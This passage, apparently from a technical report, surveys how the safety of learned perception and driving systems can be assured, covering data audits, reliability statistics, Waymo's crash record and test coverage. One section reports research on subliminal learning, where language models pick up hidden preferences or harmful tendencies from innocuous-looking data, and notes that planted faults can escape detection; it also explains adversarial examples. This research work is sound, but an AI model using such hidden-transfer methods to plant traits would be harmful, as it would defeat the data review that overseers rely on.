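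Software can speed up the search for label errors but cannot yet find them all. In the earlier study of KITTI's pedestrians, Penquitt and colleagues found that even the best tools missed up to 66% of the label errors. In the 2026 audit, three purpose-built tools did worse than a list of the detector's detections that matched no label, ranked by confidence. At the best cutoff, that list contained 62% of the errors in KITTI and 44% of those in Cityscapes. Earlier studies had mostly tested such tools on errors that researchers inserted, which are easier to find than real ones.

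### What a random sample can miss

Factories have long inspected a sample of each batch instead of every item, and the same method works for data. For *CROWD* (2026), a collection of dashcam videos from cities around the world, a reviewer re-watched 225 sampled segments to check when each should start and end, and found no errors. This means, with 95% confidence, that the error rate in the whole collection is at most 1.7%.

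If a fraction p of the labels is wrong, the chance that n random picks are all correct is

(1 − p)^n

If the error rate were 1.7%, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample of 225 would be about 2%, so the sample would very probably have contained at least one. The size of the dataset hardly matters. A random sample of 3,000 images with no errors puts the error rate below about 0.1%, whether the dataset holds a hundred thousand images or ten million.

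This bound applies to the average error rate, which can be low even when the errors are concentrated in one dangerous case. Suppose that 200 of the ten million images show a person in a wheelchair at night, and that none of these people has a box. The overall error rate rises by only 0.002 percentage points, but the network may learn to ignore wheelchair users in the dark. A random sample of 3,000 images has a 6% chance of including at least one of the 200. Raising that chance to 95% takes a sample of about 150,000, and a reviewer who found one of these images would probably record a single missing box rather than a pattern.

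If the dataset contains no wheelchair users, no faulty label will show that they are missing. If a sample of 3,000 images includes none, the full dataset could contain none or as many as 10,000. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) lists too much data from common conditions, such as daylight and clear weather, as a recognised error in its own right, and this error can occur even when every label is correct.

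To find gaps, reviewers need a list of what the data should contain. They can take the conditions in the ODD, such as night, rain and roadworks, and draw a separate sample for each. This works well for the conditions on the list. Software cannot yet replace the reviewers' judgement. *MLEAP Final Report*, by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, tested tools for EASA and found none that gave a clear measure of whether data were complete and representative.

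An audit also reveals only the kind of error it is designed to find. A separate check of *CROWD* against geographical databases led to 484 corrections to the population figures for the filming locations, and re-watching the videos would not have exposed any of these errors.

### Would reading every example be enough?

If reviewers read every example and corrected every label, they would know what the data contain, but they might still not be able to predict what a network will learn from them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up a preference from data unrelated to that preference, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published the work in 2026.

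van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the experiment and repeat part of it. A "teacher" model receives an instruction to love owls, for example, and then continues lists of random numbers. A filter discards any reply that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers. The researchers fine-tune a "student", which is a fresh copy of the model the teacher came from, on the remaining lists. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it says "owl" more often than a control student whose numbers came from a teacher without the instruction. Cloud and colleagues also tried computer code and written reasoning instead of numbers, and a tendency towards harmful behaviour instead of a favourite animal.

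The effect can be large. In the repeat, a student whose teacher was instructed to love Donald Trump mentioned him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. No one would have noticed the preference by reading the numbers. A simple classifier trained to tell a teacher's lists from the control lists scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. The effect was also inconsistent. It was weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves, it ran in the opposite direction for a few animals, and one of the three models, Ministral 8B, hardly changed.

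The likely explanation is that the instruction slightly shifts the teacher's probabilities for the next number. Training pushes the student to reproduce these shifts, and because the student started from the same weights as the teacher, the weight changes that reproduce them also tend to reproduce the preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) reports earlier work which found that most of the transfer depends on the rare places where teachers with different preferences would choose different numbers. A student built on a different model from the teacher's usually does not acquire the trait, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which transfer between different models was possible when the teacher's questions covered a broad range of subjects.

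Amjith and colleagues found that the effect extends to how models respond to images. They trained 56 students on numbers alone, starting from a model that handles both text and images, and then recorded each student's internal response to 160 unrelated pictures, such as clouds. In 53 of the students, the response had moved towards pictures of the teacher's favourite thing. For animals and colours the average movement was small, about 5% of the distance between pictures of the favourite and pictures of similar things, but it could still affect a larger system's output. When an image generator used the student of a teacher that favoured cats to interpret the prompt "My favorite cute creature", the share of cats in its pictures rose by 9 percentage points. Students with a favourite colour had almost no effect on the colours the generator produced.

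*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on whether the effect is general. LoRA reduces the compute needed for fine-tuning by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. In the paper's experiments, the effect was strongest for add-ons of moderate size and disappeared when all the weights were trained. It also depended on the text placed before each question. A student model whose teacher favored wolves mentioned them in 50% of its answers when this text matched the training, and in 13% when the text was left out. The original model mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers.

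Their results make accidental transfer look less likely in a well-controlled process, but LoRA is widely used, and a company that buys a model may not know how the supplier fine-tuned it. A trait can also pass from one model to later ones. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), each model produced training data for the next, and a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly along the chain.

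None of these experiments produced a pedestrian detector with a dangerous fault. A network trained from scratch on camera images and human labels has no teacher model with the same starting weights, so its risk is probably much lower. The risk is greater when developers use a large model to write or label the training data for a smaller, related model. The experiments matter for assurance because they disprove the general rule that harmless-looking data produce a harmless model, which reviewers would like to rely on. Deliberately planted faults can also escape detection.

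Defences are at an early stage. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes methods for picking out suspect parts of a dataset. It also describes a method that keeps a trait from showing when only a minority of several datasets carry it, though the model may still learn the trait. Amjith and colleagues had more success examining the model than the data. They compared each student's weights with the original model's, translated the difference into words, and identified the trait in nearly every case. An engineer needs the original weights to do this, and a fault that matters in a car may not correspond to a single word.

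### Tracing a behaviour back to its examples

Training-data attribution starts with something the network does and estimates how that would change if certain examples had not been in the training data. The direct way to find out is to remove the examples and retrain, but doing this for each of ten million images would mean training the network ten million times.

Researchers therefore give every example an importance w, which is 1 if training uses it normally and 0 if training leaves it out. They calculate how quickly some measured output f, such as the network's error on one test picture, changes as w changes. For a set S of examples, the estimate is

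f(without S) ≈ f(all data) − Σ ∂f/∂wᵢ, summed over the examples i in S

Suppose that raising one training image's importance by 1% increases the error on a picture of a motorcycle by 0.0002. The slope is then 0.02, so removing the training image should reduce the error by about 0.02. This estimate assumes that the error changes linearly as the image's importance falls from 1 to 0, and that the effects of several examples add up.

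For large networks, the slopes used to be rough approximations. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) calculate them exactly by working backwards through every step of training. They tested the method by removing different random 1% subsets of the training data, retraining without each one, and comparing the predicted error with the actual error. For a small image classifier, the correlation was 0.96, where 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. Quirke and colleagues found a similar gap when they retrained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, 400 times. The exact method scored 0.98, while three methods that need less computation scored 0.39, 0.26 and 0.18.

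Accurate attribution is therefore possible, but mainly for whoever controls the training. The exact method needs the network's intermediate states, which a company that downloads or buys a finished model does not have. It also requires engineers to fix every random choice, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Otherwise, two training runs on the same data produce different networks, and no method can trace that difference to the data. The problem is severe for learned controllers. *RL-IF* (2026) found that removing one record of a simulated robot's experience often made a negligible difference to its final behaviour, while retrained controllers varied substantially by chance.

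Attribution methods that need less computation become less reliable when many documents teach the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught language models invented facts, so they knew which documents each answer came from. TRAK, one such method, found the right document about 90% of the time when each fact appeared in one document, but fewer than 10% of the right documents when each fact appeared in 50. Irrelevant documents worded like the question made TRAK fail almost every time, but a plain keyword search still did well.

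Yu and colleagues attributed much of the problem to averaging, because only a few words in each document carried the evidence and the methods averaged them with all the others. They raised the success rate of several methods by 35 to 72 percentage points by scoring only the most relevant words and changing the formula so that it no longer ignored words the model already predicted confidently. Nobody has shown that these changes work for video, where thousands of frames may show nearly the same street.

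After an accident, an investigator could use attribution to find mislabelled images that contributed to the system missing a motorcycle. Attribution is less useful for approving a system beforehand, because the calculation starts from an observed behaviour and the worrying behaviours are those that nobody has seen yet. It also cannot identify an image that should have been in the dataset but wasn't.

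### Who has a right to see the data

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates the data used to develop AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The audits of KITTI and ImageNet show why that qualification is necessary. Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on the market, full access to these datasets where they need it for their work.

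The two articles take effect at different times. According to Cooley, amendments postponing the duties for high-risk systems entered into force on 27 July 2026. Under the new dates in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the part of the Act that contains Article 10 will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU laws regulate. Market surveillance authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, as Data Protection Report (2026) explains, although enforcement has to wait until each country has set up its authority. As of December 2026, the data duties these authorities would enforce do not yet apply.

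The amendments also make it easier to inspect data for bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that they extend the legal basis for processing personal data for this purpose. A reviewer checking whether a detector works equally well for people of every skin colour may need information that privacy law would otherwise restrict.

Aircraft and cars are largely outside this scheme. Under the 2024 text, the data duties apply to regulated products such as medical devices, but aviation and road vehicles remain under their own safety laws. The EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it adds new rules on AI to those laws. Where Article 74 applies, the right of access belongs to the authorities, so a manufacturer that buys a trained detector must negotiate access to its training data in the contract.

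## How much failure-free operation would prove that failures are rare?

A carmaker that cannot see a supplier's training data can still test the finished detector statistically, by running it and counting its mistakes. The tester needs to know only how many trials the component went through, how many it failed, and whether the trials resembled real use. The method therefore works for a pump, a hand-written program or a neural network, but it takes a lot of testing.

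### The rule of three

The chance that a component gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, as for a random sample of labels, except that p is now the fraction of trials on which the component fails. The trials must be independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chance of failure on another. To find the highest p that a clean record leaves plausible, the tester sets this chance to 5%:

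(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a component completes n trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A component with a higher failure rate would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of passing. For example, if 3,000 images chosen at random from a dataset contain no errors, the dataset's error rate is below about 0.1%, with the same confidence. For failures that occur over time, n is the number of hours of operation.

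| Target failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One unit running day and night | Units needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months | 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 34 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3,400 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342,000 |

These are the FAA's targets for minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic failures. A manufacturer with 34 prototypes could complete the test for major failures in a year, but nobody can run the test for catastrophic failures.

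The figures in the table also apply only if the test produces no failures. One failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the test has to run more than 50% longer to support the same claim. Even a component whose true failure rate is a tenth of the target has a 26% chance of failing at least once during the original test.

### Attempts to shorten the test

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) looked for ways around these numbers in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A program is either right or wrong on a given input, so they treated the inputs, which come from the outside world, as the source of randomness. The same reasoning applies to a network with frozen weights.

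A flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight runs for ten billion hours, on average, before it fails. A tester would wait about 1.14 million years to see a failure with one copy of the system, or about 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

Developers normally fix the bugs they find in testing, so Butler and Finelli also considered reliability growth models, which use the falling failure rate during debugging to predict the rate after the next repair. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first bug was removed and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the projected time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000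 years.

Faster testing helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a program handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the tester can expect to reach the target in about 16 days. Flight-control software reads its inputs ten or more times a second, so faster testing saves little time, and someone must also determine whether each output is correct. A camera-based detector, which processes a stream of frames, has both problems.

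Separate teams could also write three versions of the program, and the system could use the majority output. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs. If they fail independently, two of them will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the system would fail roughly once in 100 million hours. If they don't fail independently, it could fail as often as about once in 100 hours.

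In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. For more reliable programs, testing cannot establish whether failures are independent. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures happen once in ten million hours. A tester who ran the system for a century would probably see no joint failure, assume independence, and calculate a failure rate several hundred times too low.

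Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain that one reason versions fail together is that some inputs are harder than others for every version. This probably applies even more to learned components. Two networks trained on the same street images have the same gaps in their training data, so a second network is weak protection against those gaps.

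### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini asked how long a system that has already run for t₀ hours without failure is likely to keep going. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate, called a prior, and updates it with the evidence. For an observer who starts with no opinion at all, the chance of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

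After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has a 91% chance of lasting another 100 hours and a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000. It would need to run for a billion hours without failure to have a 50% chance of lasting another billion.

A favourable prior improves the prediction, but the prediction then depends mostly on the prior. In one example, an observer wants even odds of a million failure-free hours and can test for only 1,000. The observer essentially has to start the test already believing in the million hours.

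A development method's past successes might justify such a belief. If a method has produced a good enough system in all n of its previous uses, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds again is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Ten successes in ten past projects give a probability of 11/12 that the next system will succeed, which leaves an 8% chance that it falls short. That is far too high for a component whose failure could bring down an airliner. The calculation also holds only if the new project resembles the old ones, and engineers have no accepted measure of how similar two software projects are.

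The one-in-a-billion target is still reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini point out that at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure in any given system, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The fleet would fly roughly 100 million hours in that time, a thirtieth of the failure-free hours needed under the rule of three, so even a perfect record over its whole life would not confirm the target.

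Engineers drew opposite conclusions from these papers. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that some used the impossibility of a statistical proof to defend the aviation standard, which grades the development process instead. Others wanted to stop attaching probabilities to design faults. Littlewood and Strigini accept neither position. They think people who disagree about which practices make software safer are disagreeing about probabilities, and should say so.

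They also argue that careful development raises a program's "probability of perfection", the chance that it contains no dangerous fault at all, because reviews, proofs and debugging aim to remove every fault. This is different from showing that the program has a low failure rate. An engineer can reasonably hope for perfection in a short program with a complete specification. It is much harder to claim for a pedestrian detector, which everyone expects to make some errors, so the usual justification for trusting level A software without a statistical proof applies poorly to perception software.

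### Road deaths and test miles

Cars have a less demanding target, because the obvious comparison is with human drivers. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing that driverless cars have a rate no higher than this takes 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

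The answer has hardly changed. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, put the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), which means 272 million failure-free miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the distance to 303 million miles, since the test gets longer as human driving gets safer.

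A car only as safe as a human driver would have a 95% chance of failing the test by causing a death within those miles. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how many miles it would take to detect an improvement when some deaths occur. If the car's fatality rate is 20% below the human rate, a test needs about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rate is only 5% lower, the test needs 215 billion miles.

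Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so measuring the injury rate takes much less driving. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock found that 3.9 million injury-free miles would show that the cars match this rate, and that 161 million miles would be enough to detect a 20% improvement on it. They concluded that developers could not establish a low fatality rate by test driving before putting the cars on sale, and that regulators would have to plan for learning about the cars' safety afterwards.

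### Giving credit for earlier evidence

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only a car's mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher objected that nobody would develop a vehicle without first taking many precautions. The researcher and colleagues had reworked the problem to ask how much driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify.

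Their approach belongs to a family of methods called conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate, which few engineers could defend. The conservative version needs only one statement about the prior, and then uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with it. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) likewise starts from an expert's claim about a failure probability and the expert's confidence in it.

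Suppose engineers can defend the statement "we are 90% confident that this car's fatality rate is at most a tenth of the human rate". Many priors fit it. The analyst picks the one that makes a clean record least reassuring. This prior puts the 90% at exactly a tenth of the human rate, the worst value that the statement allows. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to catch. If θ is the engineers' confidence, ε the good rate and p the human rate, then after n miles without a death the confidence that the car is no worse than a human driver is at least

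θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

With p at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles and ε at a tenth of that, the distances are as follows.

| Confidence before driving that the rate is at most a tenth of the human rate | Miles without a death to reach 95% confidence that it is no worse than human |
|---|---|
| 10% | 519 million |
| 50% | 297 million |
| 90% | 75 million |
| 95% | None |

Engineers who are 90% confident before testing need to drive just over a quarter of the 272 million miles, while those who are 50% confident need to drive the full distance. In the 90% case, most of the final confidence predates the testing, so the argument is only as strong as the evidence for that initial 90%.

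Past projects are unlikely to supply the evidence for this prior. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who starts with no opinion would be 90% confident that the next project will succeed after seeing eight successes in eight earlier ones. Each of those eight cars would have had to drive about 2.7 billion miles without a death to show a death rate one-tenth that of human drivers. The prior has to come from other evidence, such as a simple backup system that engineers can verify, simulations checked against real driving, or a low rate of less serious crashes.

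The method helps less in aviation. Engineers who start out 90% confident that a flight-control program has no dangerous faults would still need about 750 million hours of failure-free operation to reach 95% confidence that its failure rate is below one per billion hours. A single unit would have to run for about 85,000 years.

A death also complicates the calculation, because it rules out the fatality rate of zero that the statement about the car allows. The least favourable prior would then leave the engineers with no credit. They can avoid this only by also defending a lower limit on the rate, a limit on how safe the car could be. The mailing-list author accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the result depends heavily on people's initial confidence.

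### Error rates on a test set

For a perception network, the convenient unit is an image rather than an hour, and the network will certainly get some images wrong. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the error rate on n independent test images can stray from the true one. The chance that the two differ by ε or more is at most

2e^(−2nε²)

To know the error rate to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence, a developer sets ε to 0.001 and the chance of exceeding that margin to 0.05. The test then needs n = ln 40 / (2 × 0.001²), or about 1.8 million images. Halving the margin to 0.05 points would quadruple the number.

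Hoeffding's inequality requires far more images than the 3,000 failure-free trials in the rule of three because it holds for any error rate, including 50%, where chance variation is greatest. The measured error rate varies less for a network that is wrong about 1% of the time, and the usual approximation gives the same margin with about 38,000 images.

The guarantee also assumes that the test images had no influence on the network. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, warns that developers who evaluate several models on one test set must control this carefully or lose the guarantee. If a team fixes 100 candidate models in advance and picks the one with the best score, Hoeffding's inequality can still provide the guarantee for that model, but the test set must grow to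 about 4.1 million images. If the engineers look at the errors and adjust the model to fix them, the larger test set is no longer enough and they need new images.

Independent test cases are even harder to obtain. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes a network that finds the runway in camera images for an autonomous cargo aircraft. The network is allowed to miss the runway on at most one approach in 10,000. The final test set holds 3,488 real images, but they come from only nine flights, so images from the same flight are not independent tests.

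Consecutive images of one approach show nearly the same scene, so they are not independent trials. If they were, and the network made no errors, the rule of three would put the error rate per image below about one in 1,160. The target concerns approaches, however, and nine approaches without a failure, counted as nine trials, show with 95% confidence only that the network fails on fewer than 28% of approaches. Showing that it meets the target this way would take about 30,000 failure-free approaches. Durand and colleagues instead estimate the failure rate from simulated approaches, concentrating on the conditions where the network starts to fail, so the estimate depends on how realistic the simulator is.

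### Why the training data give no useful bound

A developer usually has far more training images than test images, so it is tempting to derive a guarantee from them. Learning theory provides such guarantees, called generalisation bounds. The difficulty is that training chose the weights to suit these very images. A simple bound allows for this by counting K, the number of different networks that training could have produced. With confidence 1 − δ,

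true error ≤ training error + √[(ln K + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

For a network with ten million weights, each stored as 32 bits, and ten million training images, K is 2 to the power of 320 million and the square root is about 3.3. The bound therefore guarantees only that the true error rate is at most 330 percentage points above the training error, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%. Reducing this margin to 0.1 percentage points would take more than 100 trillion images.

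Large image networks can memorise a training set with random labels, reaching zero training error while doing no better than guesswork on new images. A bound on the error for new images that is based only on the network's size and training error has to allow for that outcome, even when the labels are correct and the network has learned patterns that hold for new images. Researchers have derived tighter bounds from properties of the trained network, such as how far a program can compress it. Some of these bounds are below 100% error, but for large networks they usually remain well above the error measured on a fresh test set. They also assume that the training images are a random sample of the images the network will process in use, which is rarely true of images that developers selected or bought.

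### Waymo's record

The largest public test of a learned driving system took place after its release. Waymo reports that its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes, regardless of fault | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
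| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 86% fewer that injured cyclists and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists. Its own crash counts come from the reports that NHTSA requires of driverless car operators. The human crash rates come from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Because some districts are more dangerous than others, Waymo weights the human rates by where its cars drive.

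Many choices in such a comparison can bias the result. About a third of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate for "any reported injury." It doesn't adjust the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably understates its advantage there. Waymo counts crashed vehicles both for itself and for human drivers. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with human crashes would make Waymo look nearly twice as bad.

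The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers and older cars, and the mileage data do not allow an adjustment for time of day. A study of insurance claims, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, found that over 25 million miles Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer vehicles explain little of the gap.

Waymo does the analysis itself, but it publishes the data, and journals have reviewed its method. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), for example, applies the method to the first 56.7 million miles.

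The mileage comfortably supports the injury claims. It exceeds the 161 million miles that Kalra and Paddock said were needed to demonstrate a 20% improvement, and the measured improvement is several times larger. The data are sufficient even for serious crashes, where the published figures imply about three for Waymo against 58 for human drivers over the same distance. A count of three could plausibly occur by chance if the true average were as high as nearly nine, but that is still far below 58.

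At the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles. Even if Waymo had no deaths over that distance, we would have just under 95% confidence that it matches the average. Waymo states that it does not yet have enough miles for a significant result on fatal crashes. It counts them with serious injuries and publishes no separate comparison. The national rate is also a rough benchmark for Waymo, because it covers freeways and country roads and counts people killed instead of vehicles involved.

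A large improvement would take far fewer miles to demonstrate than the 11 billion that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a small one. Suppose Waymo's true fatality rate were 80% below the national average. After about 570 million miles, the fleet would have an 87% chance of having had two deaths or fewer, which would show with 95% confidence that its rate was below the average. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million miles at the end of March, and the fleet added about 50 million in the next three months. At that pace, it would reach 570 million around the end of 2027.

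### When conditions or software change

The 95% in these calculations covers bad luck in the sample. It does not cover a sample that differs from the future.

Replaying a recorded drive through a frozen network adds nothing to the count of failure-free operation, because the network produces the same outputs. New evidence requires new situations, and vehicles in one fleet share many of them. Thirty-four cars driving in one city for a year accumulate 34 years of operation but only one winter. If a power cut darkens every traffic light in the city, the whole fleet meets the same hazard on the same evening, and its response is closer to one trial than to hundreds. A fleet can therefore gather strong evidence about common hazards but almost none about rare events that affect all its cars at once.

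Using the software in new conditions also weakens the evidence. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that nobody could convert a program's measured reliability in one environment into a figure for another. Waymo's five areas get no appreciable snow, and its comparison leaves out freeways, so the 95% reduction does not apply to a snowy freeway. Testers can set up unfamiliar situations, but they must estimate how often each one occurs to calculate a failure rate.

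Software changes create a similar gap because Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many releases. The company acknowledges that analyzing each release separately would reduce statistical power, and it relies on a separate safety case to approve each new one. Suppose one release drives 34 million miles without a serious injury or death. The rule of three puts its rate of such crashes below 0.09 per million miles, which is lower than the human benchmark of 0.21. For deaths alone, the same record is consistent with a rate as high as 8.8 per 100 million miles, eight times the national average.

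Adding the miles from earlier releases would tighten that limit, but only if the new release is at least as safe. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that even a bug fix can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, and that only another long failure-free run would show that it had not. Retraining a network can change every weight, so the developer has even less reason to assume that the new release is as safe as the earlier ones.

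## Can a set of tests cover every situation?

A measured failure rate applies only to conditions like those in the test, so testers also need reason to believe that their tests covered the conditions that matter. They can't settle this by testing every possible input, because there are too many. Even a greyscale image of 10 by 10 pixels, too small to show a pedestrian clearly, has 256^100, or about 10^241, possible versions if each pixel has 256 brightness levels. A computer that had tested a billion images a second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10^27.

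Most of those images are noise that no camera will record. Testers can shorten the list by describing situations instead of pixels, using conditions such as weather, lighting and road type. But 20 conditions with five settings each can combine in about 95 trillion ways. A simulator running 1,000 tests a second would need about 3,000 years to try them all.

### Covering combinations of conditions

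Many failures depend on only a few conditions. A detector might fail whenever the sun is low and the road is wet, whatever the other 18 conditions are. Testers can therefore aim for a covering array, which is a set of tests where every pair of settings occurs together in at least one test.

If six conditions have five settings each, 25 tests are enough to cover every pair of settings for any two conditions. With the settings numbered 0 to 4, each test has a different combination of a setting a for the first condition and b for the second. The settings for the other four conditions are the remainders when a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b and a + 4b are divided by 5. If a is 2 and b is 4, these are 1, 0, 4 and 3. The settings of any two conditions determine a and b, so each pair occurs in exactly one test. No smaller set can work, because two conditions alone have 25 combinations and each test covers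 only one of them. *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables* (Grömping, 2026) describes the general form of this construction.

*On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) reports that seven conditions need at least 29 tests. The smallest possible number of tests is unknown for most larger cases, but adding conditions never lowers it. In *Covering and Radius-covering Arrays* (2019), Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues found sets of 38 tests for 12 conditions and 40 for 13.

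For 20 conditions, 50 tests are enough. Each condition gets a different pair of labels from 1 to 6. In the first 25 tests, each condition takes its values from the column of the six-condition array that matches its first label, and in the next 25 it uses the column that matches its second. Any two conditions differ in at least one label, so at least one half of the tests includes every combination of their values.

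Running 50 tests takes far less work than running 95 trillion, but the 50 tests leave out most of the larger combinations. Any four conditions, for example, have 625 combinations of settings, and 50 tests can include at most 50 of them.

| Settings combined | Combinations to cover | Most that 50 tests could cover |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,750 | 100% |
| 3 | 142,500 | 40% |
| 4 | About 3 million | 8% |
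| 6 | About 606 million | 0.3% |

Larger combinations of factors can cause fatal failures. *Autonomous Systems*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode that involved a rare combination of four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, and the truck's height and angle relative to the car. The page also cites research in which all or nearly all failures involved at most six factors, and it recommends covering combinations of about that size.

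Covering every six-way combination is feasible in simulation. With about 316,000 randomly chosen tests, the expected number of missed combinations falls below one, so some set of that size must cover them all. If each test took a minute, 100 computers could run the whole set in just over two days.

The guarantee covers only the conditions and settings on the list. If nobody listed the colour of trucks, a test set could cover every six-way combination without including a white truck. "Heavy rain at dusk" also describes countless images, and passing a test shows only that the network handled one of them.

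### Filling in between the tests

For a network, the equivalent of metal's smooth response to load is a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the output can change. A function f has a Lipschitz constant L if, for any two inputs x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × ‖x − y‖

Here ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the inputs, taken as the largest difference in any single number.

Suppose a network reports a runway when its score is above zero, each number in its input can range from 0 to 1, and L is 10. Testers divide each number's range into ten equal steps and test the centre of every cell in the resulting grid. Every untested input is then within 0.05 of a tested one, so their scores differ by at most 0.5. If every tested score is above 0.5, the network will report a runway for every input in the grid.

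This takes 10 tests for one input, 100 for two and 100,000 for five. Twenty inputs require 10^20 tests, which would take a computer running a million tests a second about three million years. The 100-pixel image requires 10^100. The method therefore suits a controller that reads a few numbers much better than a detector that reads camera images.

Engineers also need a value for L. They can get a safe one by multiplying together the most that each layer could amplify a change. If each of 20 layers could triple a change, L would be about 3.5 billion, and the grid would have to be impossibly fine. The true L is usually far lower, because the worst cases in different layers rarely line up. Measuring slopes at sampled inputs doesn't give a safe value, since the slope may be steeper elsewhere.

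Networks that process images can be very sensitive to tiny changes in many pixels because the effects add up. For example, a score might sum 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If someone brightens every pixel with a positive weight by 1% of full brightness and darkens the rest by the same amount, the score rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. That could flip the answer, although a person would hardly notice the change. A random change of the same size typically shifts the score by only about 0.01, because most of the effects cancel.

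Researchers use the term "adversarial example" for an input altered in this way to cause an error. For small changes to its input, a deep network often behaves much like a weighted sum. It can therefore pass thousands of tests with random noise and still give a wrong answer for an image very close to a tested one.

Low sensitivity doesn't make a network correct either. When a distant traffic light turns from green to red, only a few pixels change, but the network's output has to change too.

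### Does neuron coverage find faults?
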